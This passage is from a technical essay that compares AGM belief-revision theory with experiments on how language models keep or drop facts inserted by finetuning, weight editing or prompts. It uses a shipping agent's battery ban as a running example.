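The beliefs were less firm than those from SDF. When a user objected twice that reliable sources said the opposite, the new model kept asserting the fact more often than a model that was only given it in a prompt, but less often than a model trained on that one fact. The new model also did worse with events after its training data ended, such as a new regulation, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt. But a designer may not mind if the shipping agent says that its instructions mention a ban, as long as it obeys the ban.

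Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle layers into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. A false fact in the tag produced many of these words in the original model, but in the trained model it produced about as few as a true fact did. They also tried a further round of training that penalized any mention of the tag. This raised the scores, but they warn that it may have suppressed mentions of the tag without changing what the model believes.

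### Are the consequences held as firmly as the fact?

Under Dominance, a belief is never more entrenched than what follows from it. The nearest thing to a test is *What happens when you train models on false facts*, which reports on three egregious falsehoods implanted by SDF in Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters. A probe gave a probability for each implanted fact and for 20 related statements that the fact makes more likely. For instance, if astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. These are the average probabilities in the larger model:

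| Implanted fact | The fact, before and after | Related statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes need frozen butter and other odd steps | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| The results of arithmetic depend on where you are | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

Only the last fact made related statements more probable too. In the smaller model, however, related statements became more probable in all three cases, by 0.05 to 0.27, but the probabilities of unrelated statements also changed. Weight editing showed a similar tension between making the intended changes and preserving everything else.

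The training also made the models worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones in general. In the larger model, the gap between the average probabilities of plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes this to exposure to false facts, but training on a set of mathematics problems also narrowed the gap, to 0.75, so some of the effect may come from training on any unusual material. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact also became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones.

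None of this refutes Dominance, because the related statements do not strictly follow from the implanted facts. Schools may ignore a dwarf planet, for example. The probability a model gives a statement also doesn't measure how hard the belief is to dislodge. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* calls for the same caution. It found that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on a model's answers the further a question was from the training topics. Political association may reasonably weaken with distance, unlike logical consequence.

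A proper test needs a strict consequence of the implanted fact. For example, "cakes bake at 450°F" implies "cakes bake above 400°F". A tester would implant the first statement, argue against the second until the model rejected it, and then request a cake recipe. If the recipe still used 450°F, the model would have violated Closure. Dominance predicts that, across many such runs, dislodging "above 400°F" never takes less pressure than dislodging "450°F". Slocum and colleagues did not measure this, because in their pressure tests they asked about the implanted fact itself.

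### Is a conjunction as firm as its weaker part?

The entrenchment conditions imply that "p and q" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q. None of these studies tested a conjunction. The model that received 20 false facts at once would be a good one to test first.

The tester would need a fixed series of challenges for each fact, such as a plain question, a warning about false training, a debate and a contrary search result. Because answers vary between runs, the tester could measure a fact's firmness by the mildest challenge that makes the model abandon it in more than half of 100 runs. This assumes that the challenges have the same order of difficulty for every fact, which the tester would have to check. The tester would then challenge "p and q" as a whole without hinting at which part is wrong. According to the theory, the model should give up the conjunction at the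 same challenge as the weaker fact and keep asserting the firmer one.

A model that held more probable claims more firmly would give up a conjunction sooner than the weakest fact in it, and longer conjunctions would make this difference easier to see. The tester should also identify the weakest fact in one half of the runs and measure its firmness in the other half. Otherwise, chance variation in a few runs would make some fact look weaker than it is.

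### The web of belief

In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people test their beliefs against experience as a web, not one at a time. Logic, common sense and established science lie near the center, and particular observations and assumptions lie near the edge. People are reluctant to revise the central beliefs because so much else depends on them. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed another planet, which turned out to be Neptune.

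Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether the models of the time, up to GPT-4, did the same. They wrote 1,709 cases in which an observation conflicts with a general fact, such as a young amphibian living on land when young amphibians live in water. In one task, the model chose between denying the general fact and explaining the case by special circumstances, such as food or shelter on land. In another, it chose which statement to revise: the general fact, or a statement that no special circumstances were at work. In the last task it drew its own conclusion. The table shows how often two of the models spared the general fact:

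| Model | Explain | Revise | Draw a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 61.0% | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |

If the larger model had a single stable ordering, it should have protected the same facts in every task. But the tasks are not quite equivalent. In the revision task, the model must reject a negative statement, which is confusing to read. In the first task, "young amphibians do not live in water" is a poor inference from one animal, so a model could avoid drawing it without treating the general fact as central.

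The egregious facts, which contradicted basic knowledge, were the easiest to dislodge. This looks like better evidence for Quine, but Slocum and colleagues' category mixes claims that are widely known to be false with claims that conflict with many other beliefs. For example, it includes the claim that New Zealand has a third main island, which almost everyone knows is wrong, though little else would have to change if it were right. Improbability alone may explain the pattern, without a web of belief. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked.

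A tester could separate the two explanations by choosing pairs of falsehoods to which the original model assigns equally low probability. In each pair, one falsehood would contradict a principle that many other beliefs depend on, and the other would contradict an isolated fact. If Quine's picture fits language models, the first should be harder to implant and should fail sooner when challenged.

A model's confident beliefs may not be safe from later training. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that related statements with probabilities near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, while unrelated statements showed no such pattern. This is compatible with the finding that improbable facts are hard to implant, because a belief can move far and still end up improbable. In the larger model, the probability of the baking falsehood rose by 0.38 but stayed below 0.5, while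 that of the dwarf planet claim rose by only 0.09 and ended at 0.94.

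## Does an inserted fact survive later changes?

After the ban is inserted, customers go on making claims, colleagues add other facts, and the company trains the model for new tasks. The eight AGM postulates cover one revision at a time, and they place almost no conditions on how a revision changes the ranking of worlds.

The postulates do protect b from inputs consistent with the model's current beliefs. By Vacuity, such an input removes none of those beliefs, so a report of rain in Lyon cannot remove the ban. If an input conflicts with something the model believes, b may be lost, because the outcome then depends on the new ranking.

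### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision. They apply to an epistemic state, which consists of an agent's beliefs together with the ranking that guides their revision. Aravanis lists each one with its effect on the ranking. Here p is the first input and q the second:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Effect on the ranking |
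|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | A more specific second input makes the first redundant. | Worlds where p is true keep their order. |
| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | A second input that contradicts the first cancels it. | Worlds where p is false keep their order. |
| DP3 | If p ∈ K ∗ q, then p ∈ (K ∗ p) ∗ q | If q alone would lead the agent to believe p, learning p first does not prevent this. | A p-world ahead of a ¬p-world stays ahead. |
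| DP4 | If ¬p ∉ K ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ (K ∗ p) ∗ q | If q alone would leave p possible, learning p first does not rule it out. | A p-world level with or ahead of a ¬p-world does not fall behind it. |

Full-meet revision fails here because it ranks all worlds outside the agent's beliefs as equally plausible, which erases the order that DP1 and DP2 require revision to preserve.

Under DP2, a customer can undo the designer's insertion with one sentence. The battery model believed ¬b before the designer inserted b. If a customer then denies the ban, DP2 requires the result to be K ∗ ¬b, which equals K. The model returns to exactly the beliefs it started with, including the belief that device A may fly.

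### Natural and lexicographic revision

Suppose the customer claims only that device A may go by air (c) and says nothing about the ban. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates do not determine the outcome, and two well-known methods that satisfy them give different results.

Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed, moves only the most plausible worlds where the input is true to the top of the ranking and keeps the others in their old order. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed, moves every world where the input is true above every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

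To compare them, protect the rule by leaving (a, b, c) out of the ranking, and let the model give up c more readily than a. One ranking of this kind is in the second column:

| Place | Before the ban | After b, natural | After b, lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, not b, c | a, b, not c | a, b, not c |
| 2 | a, not b, not c | a, not b, c | not a, b, c |
| 3 | not a, not b, c | a, not b, not c | not a, b, not c |
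| 4 | a, b, not c | not a, not b, c | a, not b, c |
| 5 | not a, b, c | not a, b, c | a, not b, not c |
| 6 | not a, not b, not c | not a, not b, not c | not a, not b, c |
| 7 | not a, b, not c | not a, b, not c | not a, not b, not c |

Both methods give the designer the intended result at first. The model believes the ban (b), keeps the battery label (a) and refuses to fly device A. Then it learns c, the customer's claim. Under natural revision, the first world where c is true is (a, not b, c), so the model drops the ban. Under lexicographic revision, it is (not a, b, c), so the model keeps the ban and drops the label. Before the customer's claim, the two models would have given the same answer to any question about a, b or c.

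Lexicographic revision protects the ban from only one such claim. After the model learns c, the most plausible world is (not a, b, c), followed by (a, not b, c). If a warehouse worker then reads out the battery label, the model moves to the second world and loses the ban. Neither the customer nor the worker mentioned the ban, but both of their claims are more recent than it, and together with the rule they imply that it is false. A model with b and the rule in a protected core would have given up the customer's claim instead.

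### Believing a little more each time

Direct denials are a problem for the designer because the Success postulate requires the agent to believe the latest input, however many earlier inputs it contradicts. *Improvement Operators* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2008) replaces Success with a weaker condition, under which an input becomes more plausible each time it arrives and the agent believes it after enough repetitions.

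A simple operator of this kind gives each world a number of penalty points. Every input adds one point to each world where it is false, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds with the fewest points. Let the seven worlds in the second column above start with 0 to 6 points, in order. The best world without the ban then has 0 points and the best world with it has 3. After n insertions of b and m denials, they have n and 3 + m, so the model believes b exactly when

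n − m > 3

The model needs four insertions to believe the ban, and ten insertions would withstand six denials. This is an improvement over AGM revision, but the protection depends on the number of insertions and denials, so the belief can be overturned if enough customers deny the ban.

In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's original operator, worlds move one place at a time and the ranking closes any gaps. Repetition therefore has no further effect once the ranking matches the one lexicographic revision would produce. Starting from the ranking in the last column of the table, three denials are enough to make the model stop believing b, and a fourth makes it believe ¬b, however often the designer has repeated the ban. With penalty points, repeating the ban continues to have an effect.

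Konieczny and Pino Pérez also report a problem with long runs of ordinary revision when there are finitely many atoms. Under the existing methods they discuss, the agent eventually either forgets all its old beliefs at every conflict or comes out of every conflict with a definite opinion on every question. Improvement operators avoid both outcomes because some series of inputs leads from any ranking to any other.

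### Is training a kind of iterated revision?

Training also changes a model gradually, so one could treat each adjustment of the weights as a revision. Aravanis has proved results that take this approach for networks with binary inputs and one binary output. In his translation, each possible world is an input, and the belief set represents the inputs for which the network outputs 1.

His earlier theorem states that, for any weight update, there are two sentences such that full-meet revision by the first, followed by full-meet contraction by the second, turns the belief set just before the update into the one just after it. His newer theorem replaces the full-meet operations with lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction, which satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl conditions. With this change, a single pair of operations covers the whole training run.

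The earlier theorem does not rule out any change in beliefs, even one caused by scrambling the weights at random. If the two belief sets have no worlds in common, the first sentence can be a complete description of the new set.

The newer one depends on an assumption about training. For yes-or-no answers, it means that the answer to each input changes at most once. Aravanis does not derive this assumption from belief revision, and he says that nothing guarantees it, but he found that it held in two small examples. One network learned to answer yes when at least two of its three inputs were 1, and the other learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images.

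This assumption excludes the case a designer worries about, in which a network learns to refuse parcels with type L batteries and later goes back to approving them. The network's answer has then changed twice. A theorem that assumes such reversals don't happen cannot be used to find out whether an inserted rule will last.

Even where the assumption holds, the two sentences cannot predict the update, because they come from comparing the network before and after it. A prediction would need an input fixed beforehand, and the obvious candidate is the training example. Suppose the example is one parcel that the network should approve. In Aravanis's translation, because of Success, revising by a description of that parcel leaves a network that approves that parcel and no other. Real training does not do this. So I read the theorems as a redescription of training in the vocabulary of revision, with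 the inputs chosen afterwards, rather than as a constraint on training.

*Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning method from an improvement operator. Its classifier gives every possible input a score and accepts those at or below a threshold. A positive example adds penalty points to each input based on how many of its features differ from the example's. When an example is negative, the inputs most like it get the most points. After each example, the classifier resets the threshold to the value that best separates all the examples so far.

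Here the inputs are fixed in advance, so the method can fail, and the researchers tested it on 58 datasets. It performed about as well as Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, but not as well as more advanced methods such as neural networks. The order of the examples doesn't affect the result, which would interest the battery designer, because an early example doesn't lose influence merely because others come after it. However, the classifier has to store every example, and it need not follow any single one. If a designer adds one refused parcel to a thousand approved ones, the classifier may still approve that parcel.

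### Firmness and finding the truth

A method that holds on to facts may also hold on to mistakes. Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, asked when an agent that uses penalty points ends up believing the truth. They allow some inputs to be false, but make two assumptions:

- Reliability: at every step, the input is more likely to be true in the actual world than in any other given world, by at least some fixed margin.
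- Independence: whether an input is true in one world has no bearing on whether it is true in another, or on any other input.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent's beliefs single out the actual world approaches 1, whatever ranking the agent starts with. This happens because each input widens the gap between a wrong world and the actual one by at least the margin on average, and chance fluctuations grow more slowly than the gap. With a margin of 0.2 and two worlds that start with the same rank, the probability that the gap is still 10 points or less is at most 0.11 after 200 inputs and 0.0003 after 500. In simulations with six atoms and a margin of 0.2, agents settled on the truth within 50 inputs on average.

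Ordinary revision cannot offer this. Because of Success, one false input makes the agent's beliefs false, even after hundreds of true ones.

By the theorem, the battery model will eventually drop a false ban if the later evidence is reliable, however often the ban was repeated at first. A true ban should survive such evidence. The theorem does not cover customers who repeat the same rumor, because they are not independent sources. It also assumes that the facts stay the same, but regulators can repeal bans. At a margin of 0.2, 500 inputs build up an average gap of about 100 points, and after a repeal the agent would need roughly 500 more inputs to close it.

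Changing beliefs as little as possible is no safer. Aravanis reports that Kevin Kelly showed that strict forms of minimal change can reduce what an agent can learn, and even cause what Kelly called inductive amnesia. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets later compared revision methods on endless streams of true information. They found that lexicographic revision could learn whatever any method could learn, given a suitable starting ranking, but natural revision could not.

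The battery example shows how this can happen. Suppose the label is wrong, so the actual world is (not a, b, c), and the model alternately receives b and c, which are both true. Under natural revision, b moves the model to (a, b, not c), c moves it to (a, not b, c), and the cycle repeats without end. The actual world is never promoted, because it is never the most plausible world in which the latest input is true. Lexicographic revision reaches it at the second input and stays there. Natural revision changes the ranking least, so it does not retain b once c arrives. However, Aravanis cites 2025 work by Edoardo Baccini and colleagues, who found that natural revision does learn everything learnable in certain finite settings where the agent can observe the negation of anything it can observe.

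### Many edits, then more training

Language models face both kinds of later change, since developers edit them repeatedly and also train them for new tasks. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested both with AlphaEdit and with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. These are their success rates on the zsRE questions before any further training:

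| Model and method | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 99.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 93.2% | 84.3% |

Success falls in every row as the number of edits grows. These totals do not show whether later edits overwrote earlier ones or whether some edits failed from the start. To find out, a tester would have to insert the ban first, check it, and check it again after each further batch of edits.

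The researchers then trained the edited models on other material, mostly commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after training with LoRA, which saves compute by training only small matrices added to the model. With 100 edits, the same training lowered the success rate by 35.4 percentage points for AlphaEdit but only 9.7 for MEMIT.

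Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are easily lost because of its own safeguard, which writes new facts in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Later training can alter those directions freely, since doing so does little harm to anything else the model is learning to predict. If this is right, the method protects old facts from the ban but leaves the ban itself easy to overwrite. Natural revision also inserts a fact with the least possible disturbance and then loses it easily, though the logic does not explain what happens in the weights.

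If we treat this training as revision by the content of the training texts, it violates Vacuity, because the texts did not contradict the edits that disappeared. It also seems to violate Inclusion, because some edits that had failed began to work after training on questions that gave no support for them. In GPT-2 XL, the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits rose by 3.4 points after full training on the unrelated commonsense questions.

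Facts from the original training hold up better than inserted ones. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) replaced 50 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned well and tracked 100 others that they left unedited. Editing reduced correct answers about the unedited facts from 100% to about 80%, and the figure then stayed near 80% through four kinds of further training. The edited facts generally did worse, although the further training data was unrelated to them.

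The comparison is slightly uneven because every edited fact was false and contradicted an answer the model had given with high confidence, while the untouched facts were true. Some of the difference may therefore come from the contradiction rather than the editing. This hardly matters to a designer, because the battery ban also contradicts an old belief.

The two studies found opposite effects from freezing the edited layers. Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted much better when they froze the edited layer and trained only later ones. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, the model retained edited facts as well as it retained untouched ones. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training all of them. One possible reason is that an edit depends on the layers before it, which compute the key under which the new fact is stored.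 If training changes those layers, the model may compute a different key and fail to retrieve the fact, even if the edited layer is unchanged. Wen and Zhang's most successful arrangement also froze the earlier layers.

### Can an edit be undone?

AGM includes a postulate about restoring beliefs, called Recovery:

If p ∈ K, then K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

An agent that gives up p and then adds it back must regain everything it believed before. In terms of possible worlds, giving up p (contraction) admits some worlds where p is false, and adding p back rules them out again.

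Recovery is the most disputed contraction postulate, and the battery example can illustrate the usual kind of objection. Suppose the model believes that device A has a type L battery. It then learns that the data sheet belonged to another device, and it stops believing that device A has any battery. Later, a photograph shows that device A does have a battery. Recovery requires the model to believe again that the battery is type L, though the photograph provides no evidence of its type.

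Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested something close to this. They edited a fact, for example changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and then changed it back with the same method rather than by restoring saved weights. The second edit contradicts the first rather than merely withdrawing it, so the closer norm is DP2, which also requires the old beliefs to return in full.

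The target fact did come back. In GPT-J, the model again preferred the original answer in at least 99.7% of cases with all three methods. The wider effects were less tidy. The table gives the share of correct preferences on questions about similar subjects. It also gives the median perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, relative to the unedited model. FT-L is ordinary training restricted to one layer:

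| Method | Similar subjects, after edit | Similar subjects, after reversal | Perplexity, after edit | Perplexity, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 79.0% | 83.9% | 1.0001 | 1.0004 |
| MEMIT | 81.3% | 83.5% | 1.0003 | 1.0003 |
| FT-L | 10.2% | 99.3% | 1.021 | 1.079 |

The jump from 10.2% to 99.3% is probably an overshoot rather than a true recovery. The similar subjects in the Darrieux example are other French speakers, such as Montesquieu, so a model that had learned to answer "French" to every such question would score perfectly. The perplexity figures fit this reading, because the reversal moved the FT-L model further from its original state.

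ROME also severely damaged both models tested in the same four of 1,000 cases. Perplexity rose above 1,000, meaning the model could hardly predict ordinary text. One of these edits changed Chicago's twin city from Warsaw to Istanbul. Reversing the edits did not repair the damage, and in two of the four cases it made the average perplexity worse. Caddeo and colleagues conclude that a reverse edit restores the fact but does not completely undo the edit. They tested only single cycles, so it is unknown how well a reversal works after many other edits. Restoring a saved copy of the weights would recover the original model exactly, but it would also discard everything the model had learned since.

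Even in theory, an edit can leave a trace after all the old beliefs return, because DP2 restores the beliefs but not necessarily the ranking. Under natural revision, inserting b and then denying it moves (a, b, not c) from fourth place to second. If the model later learns that device A may not fly, it will conclude that the ban is in force. Before the edit, it would have concluded only that the device had lost its permission. To check whether an edit is really gone, a tester should therefore give the model new information and compare its response with that of the original model.

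## Do language models follow the theory when new information arrives in a prompt?

A prompt is the easiest way to give a model a new fact, and it doesn't change the weights. The designer writes "type L batteries are barred from air freight" above the customer's first message, and later messages add to this, contradict it or withdraw something. The inputs are sentences that arrive one after another, much as the AGM postulates assume, and several groups have tested models in this setting.

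### Scoring models on the postulates

*AGM-Bench* (ICLR 2026) applies the theory most literally. In its 2,400 synthetic scenarios, a model has to update its conclusions when it receives new and possibly contradictory information. Seven leading models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated two conditions that the benchmark calls Inclusion and Preservation.

Logicians often use "preservation" for the Vacuity postulate, under which new information that doesn't conflict with existing beliefs removes none of them. But *AGM-Bench* lists Vacuity separately and describes Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs. That is closer to Parikh's relevance axiom, which is not one of the eight AGM postulates. A model that loses unrelated beliefs after a conflict therefore fails a sensible requirement that AGM doesn't impose.

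Inclusion limits what a model may add to its beliefs, although the benchmark also describes it as "minimal change", which suggests a limit on what the model gives up. A model violates Inclusion if it is told that type L batteries are banned and concludes that type M batteries are banned too. Forgetting the parcel's weight would not violate the postulate. The two faults need different repairs, so a designer would want to score them separately.

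Over several revisions, the models often kept retracted information and also dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision, but their performance declined faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so newer reasoning models may not share the pattern.

For a protected fact, the high score on Success is bad news, because a customer's denial of the ban is also new information.

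### Withdrawing a reason

Suppose device A has a type L battery and is too heavy, and either fact alone means it may not fly. The customer writes that the battery label was misread and should be ignored. The device is still too heavy, so the answer should still be no.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on cases like this. In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. For example, the scores might be 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, and B has priority. The model answers B. The next message withdraws "B has priority" and repeats the question. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In matching cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

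The models answered the initial question almost perfectly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same.

The 46.7% is an average over very different models, from 0.2% for OLMo-3-7B to 97.8% for Qwen3-32B. OLMo-3-7B was right in 98.9% of the cases where the answer should change. A program that removed B and picked the best remaining candidate would score 0% where the answer should stay the same and 100% where it should change, so OLMo-3-7B behaved almost exactly as if the message had withdrawn the candidate rather than the candidate's priority. Some of the written explanations contain the same mistake. For example, Gemma 3 27B chose one candidate for having "the highest score at 774", although the candidate who had lost priority had 837.

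Size alone does not explain the differences. The Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters kept the right answer 29.2%, 17.1% and 97.8% of the time. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that size alone does not make a model's beliefs before and after an addition to the context more consistent, though further training on code and mathematics helped.

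Letting the models write a brief reason before answering raised the average from 46.7% to 74.5%. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 97.5%, while OLMo-2-7B reached only 13.4%.

### Why a record of reasons prevents this error

A truth maintenance system like Doyle's would store two reasons for choosing B:

| Reason | In words |
|---|---|
| ({B has priority}, {}, choose B) | Choose B if B has priority. |
| ({B has the highest score}, {someone has priority}, choose B) | Choose B if B has the highest score and nobody is known to have priority. |

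At first only the priority reason holds. When the designer deletes the premise "B has priority", the program no longer believes that someone has priority. If B has the highest score, the reason based on the score now holds and "choose B" stays in. If A has the highest score, "choose B" has no reason left and goes out, and "choose A" comes in. The program never uses its earlier answer.

A language model's context contains the earlier answer, the withdrawn sentence and all the scores, but no record of which sentence supported the answer. A belief set would also lack this record, because AGM does not mark which beliefs are derived, as Almeida and Casals point out.

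In strict logic, the cases where the answer should stay the same are easier. Contraction by "B has priority" leaves the agent with no belief about whether B has priority. If B also has the highest score, B wins either way, so the agent can keep its answer as long as it still believes that A and C have no priority. If A has the highest score, the agent can conclude only that the winner is A or B. To conclude that A wins, it must treat a withdrawn priority as an absent one, as Doyle's outlists do. The models did better on the cases that need this extra assumption.

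### Stories and proofs

Park and colleagues adapted three existing datasets in the same way. In bAbI, the model works out where a person is from reports of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. These are the average scores for all ten models:

| Task | First answer right | Should stay | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change | Should change, with brief reasoning |
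|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The FOLIO result looks much like the one for the priority task, but it is weaker evidence because of three problems that the priority task avoids. First, whenever the answer should change in FOLIO or ProofWriter, the right answer is "unknown", so a model that answers "unknown" after any withdrawal scores well on those cases without checking anything. Second, the 500 FOLIO test cases come from only 24 originals, which the researchers multiplied by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions. Third, the models got many of the initial questions wrong, so not every later error comes from the withdrawal.

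Belief revision theory makes a basic distinction between giving up a belief, called contraction, and accepting its negation. In one ProofWriter mistake, Qwen3-32B did the second when it should have done the first. After a withdrawal left a statement unsupported, the model correctly wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" but then answered "false".

### Do the models go back to the evidence?

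After a withdrawal, a model could answer correctly by re-evaluating the evidence or by following a habit such as repeating its old answer. To investigate, Park and colleagues prevented the last token of the input from attending to the original evidence, to the model's first answer, or to both.

In the priority task, when the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9. This suggests the evidence mattered more than the first answer. But the other tasks didn't show this contrast. In bAbI, accuracy fell by 39.3 points when the researchers blocked both, and in FOLIO it hardly changed.

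The size of the effect in this test doesn't show whether the model ignored the evidence or worked out the answer again, because information has other routes through the model. The tokens of the withdrawal message and the repeated question had already attended to the evidence, and the last token could still attend to those tokens. The test did not block tokens that the model generated afterwards. The unblocked comparison also came from a separate run with its own first answers.

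### When models keep an outdated answer

Other tests found the opposite error. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) gave four small models a set of premises and a question, then repeated the question with edited premises. Qwen3-1.7B always revised correctly when the edit added support for a statement, but never when the edit removed the support or added a fact that defeated it. In AGM terms, it managed expansion but failed at the operations that require giving up a belief. Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to every edited question, so this wasn't evidence of caution. Dhanda ran 20 or 30 cases per model, enough to show that the errors occur but not to rank the models.

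The same model can change its answers too rarely on one dataset and too readily on another. In Dhanda's test on ProofWriter, Qwen3-4B never gave the right answer after a conclusion lost its support. Park and colleagues found that the model was right on ProofWriter 15.4% of the time when the answer should change and 49.0% when it should stay the same. On FOLIO, those figures were 91.0% and 35.6%. One test is therefore not enough to establish whether a model generally changes its answers too rarely or too readily.

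A test should include removals that change the correct answer and removals that leave it the same. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) adds and retracts information over several turns, but Park and colleagues note that it removes premises only when the answer should change. A model that changed its answer after every removal would therefore do well.

The tests also use different standards of rationality. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early dataset that tests whether a model revises its conclusion when given a new premise. Its examples follow a pattern from psychology. The premises "If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to finish" imply that she will study late in the library. When also told "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library," most people are no longer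 sure she will, and Belief-R counts giving up the conclusion as correct.

Taken literally, however, the new premise contradicts nothing, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep the conclusion. Belief-R's answer, which is to drop it, is right if "if she has an essay" was a default with unstated exceptions. A model with a perfect score on Belief-R would therefore violate an AGM postulate under the literal reading, so a tester has to decide which standard applies before counting errors.

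### Evidence, corrections and noise

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which the right answer is always clear. In one task, the model has to find a hidden rule about triples of numbers, such as "the sum is greater than 10", from examples labelled yes or no. In the other, it has to find a fault in a circuit from instrument readings. After each piece of evidence, the model lists every hypothesis that is still possible, and a program compares the list with the correct one.

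The hypotheses work like possible worlds, so some of the failures correspond exactly to AGM postulates. If new evidence is true under every remaining hypothesis, the model already believes it, and its list of hypotheses should not change. Dropping a hypothesis adds a belief without grounds, which violates Inclusion. Readmitting one gives up a belief without a conflict, which violates Vacuity. Xu and colleagues call either mistake a failed stay. In a failed update, a message corrects earlier evidence, but the model does not arrive at the new list. In a failed isolation, the model gives the right list on clean evidence but a wrong one when the conversation also contains irrelevant pressure.

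The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, first unaided, then with instructions for tracking the evidence, and then after training on the rule task alone:

| Task and failure | Unaided | With instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, failed stay | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% |
| Rules, failed update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Rules, failed isolation | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Circuits, failed stay | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% |
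| Circuits, failed update | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% |
| Circuits, failed isolation | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% |

Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. Under this rule, a model that goes wrong in 19% of runs would fail 47% of cases if runs fail independently. Larger models made fewer errors but were not reliable. In a pilot study with 135 rule problems and added noise, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%.

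Appeals to authority did more harm than the other two kinds of noise, which were messages that flattered the model's current view and messages that put the model under stress. Errors also became more frequent when the relevant evidence was further back in the conversation. A ban stated at the start of a long conversation may therefore affect the fiftieth message less than the second.

### Instructions and training

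BeliefTrack instructed Qwen3.5-9B to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore everything else, and recheck every hypothesis after a correction. This is the right procedure, but on the rule task the instructions made the model slightly worse at keeping and updating its beliefs.

Park and colleagues got a similar result with five of their models. They inserted advice such as "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred" between the withdrawal and the repeated question. When the answer should stay the same, advice to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 3.2 points, averaged over the four tasks, and general reminders to be careful raised it by 1.4 points. The baseline came from a separate run, so the slightly-under-two-point difference between the two kinds of advice is a better estimate of the specific wording's effect.

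Training helped far more. Park and colleagues trained each model on 500 to 1,000 examples from one task, which raised accuracy on that task by an average of 32 to 53 points when the answer should stay the same. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the priority task. But little of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Models trained on the priority task gained only 2 to 6 points on the others, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 16.4% to 5.6% on FOLIO.

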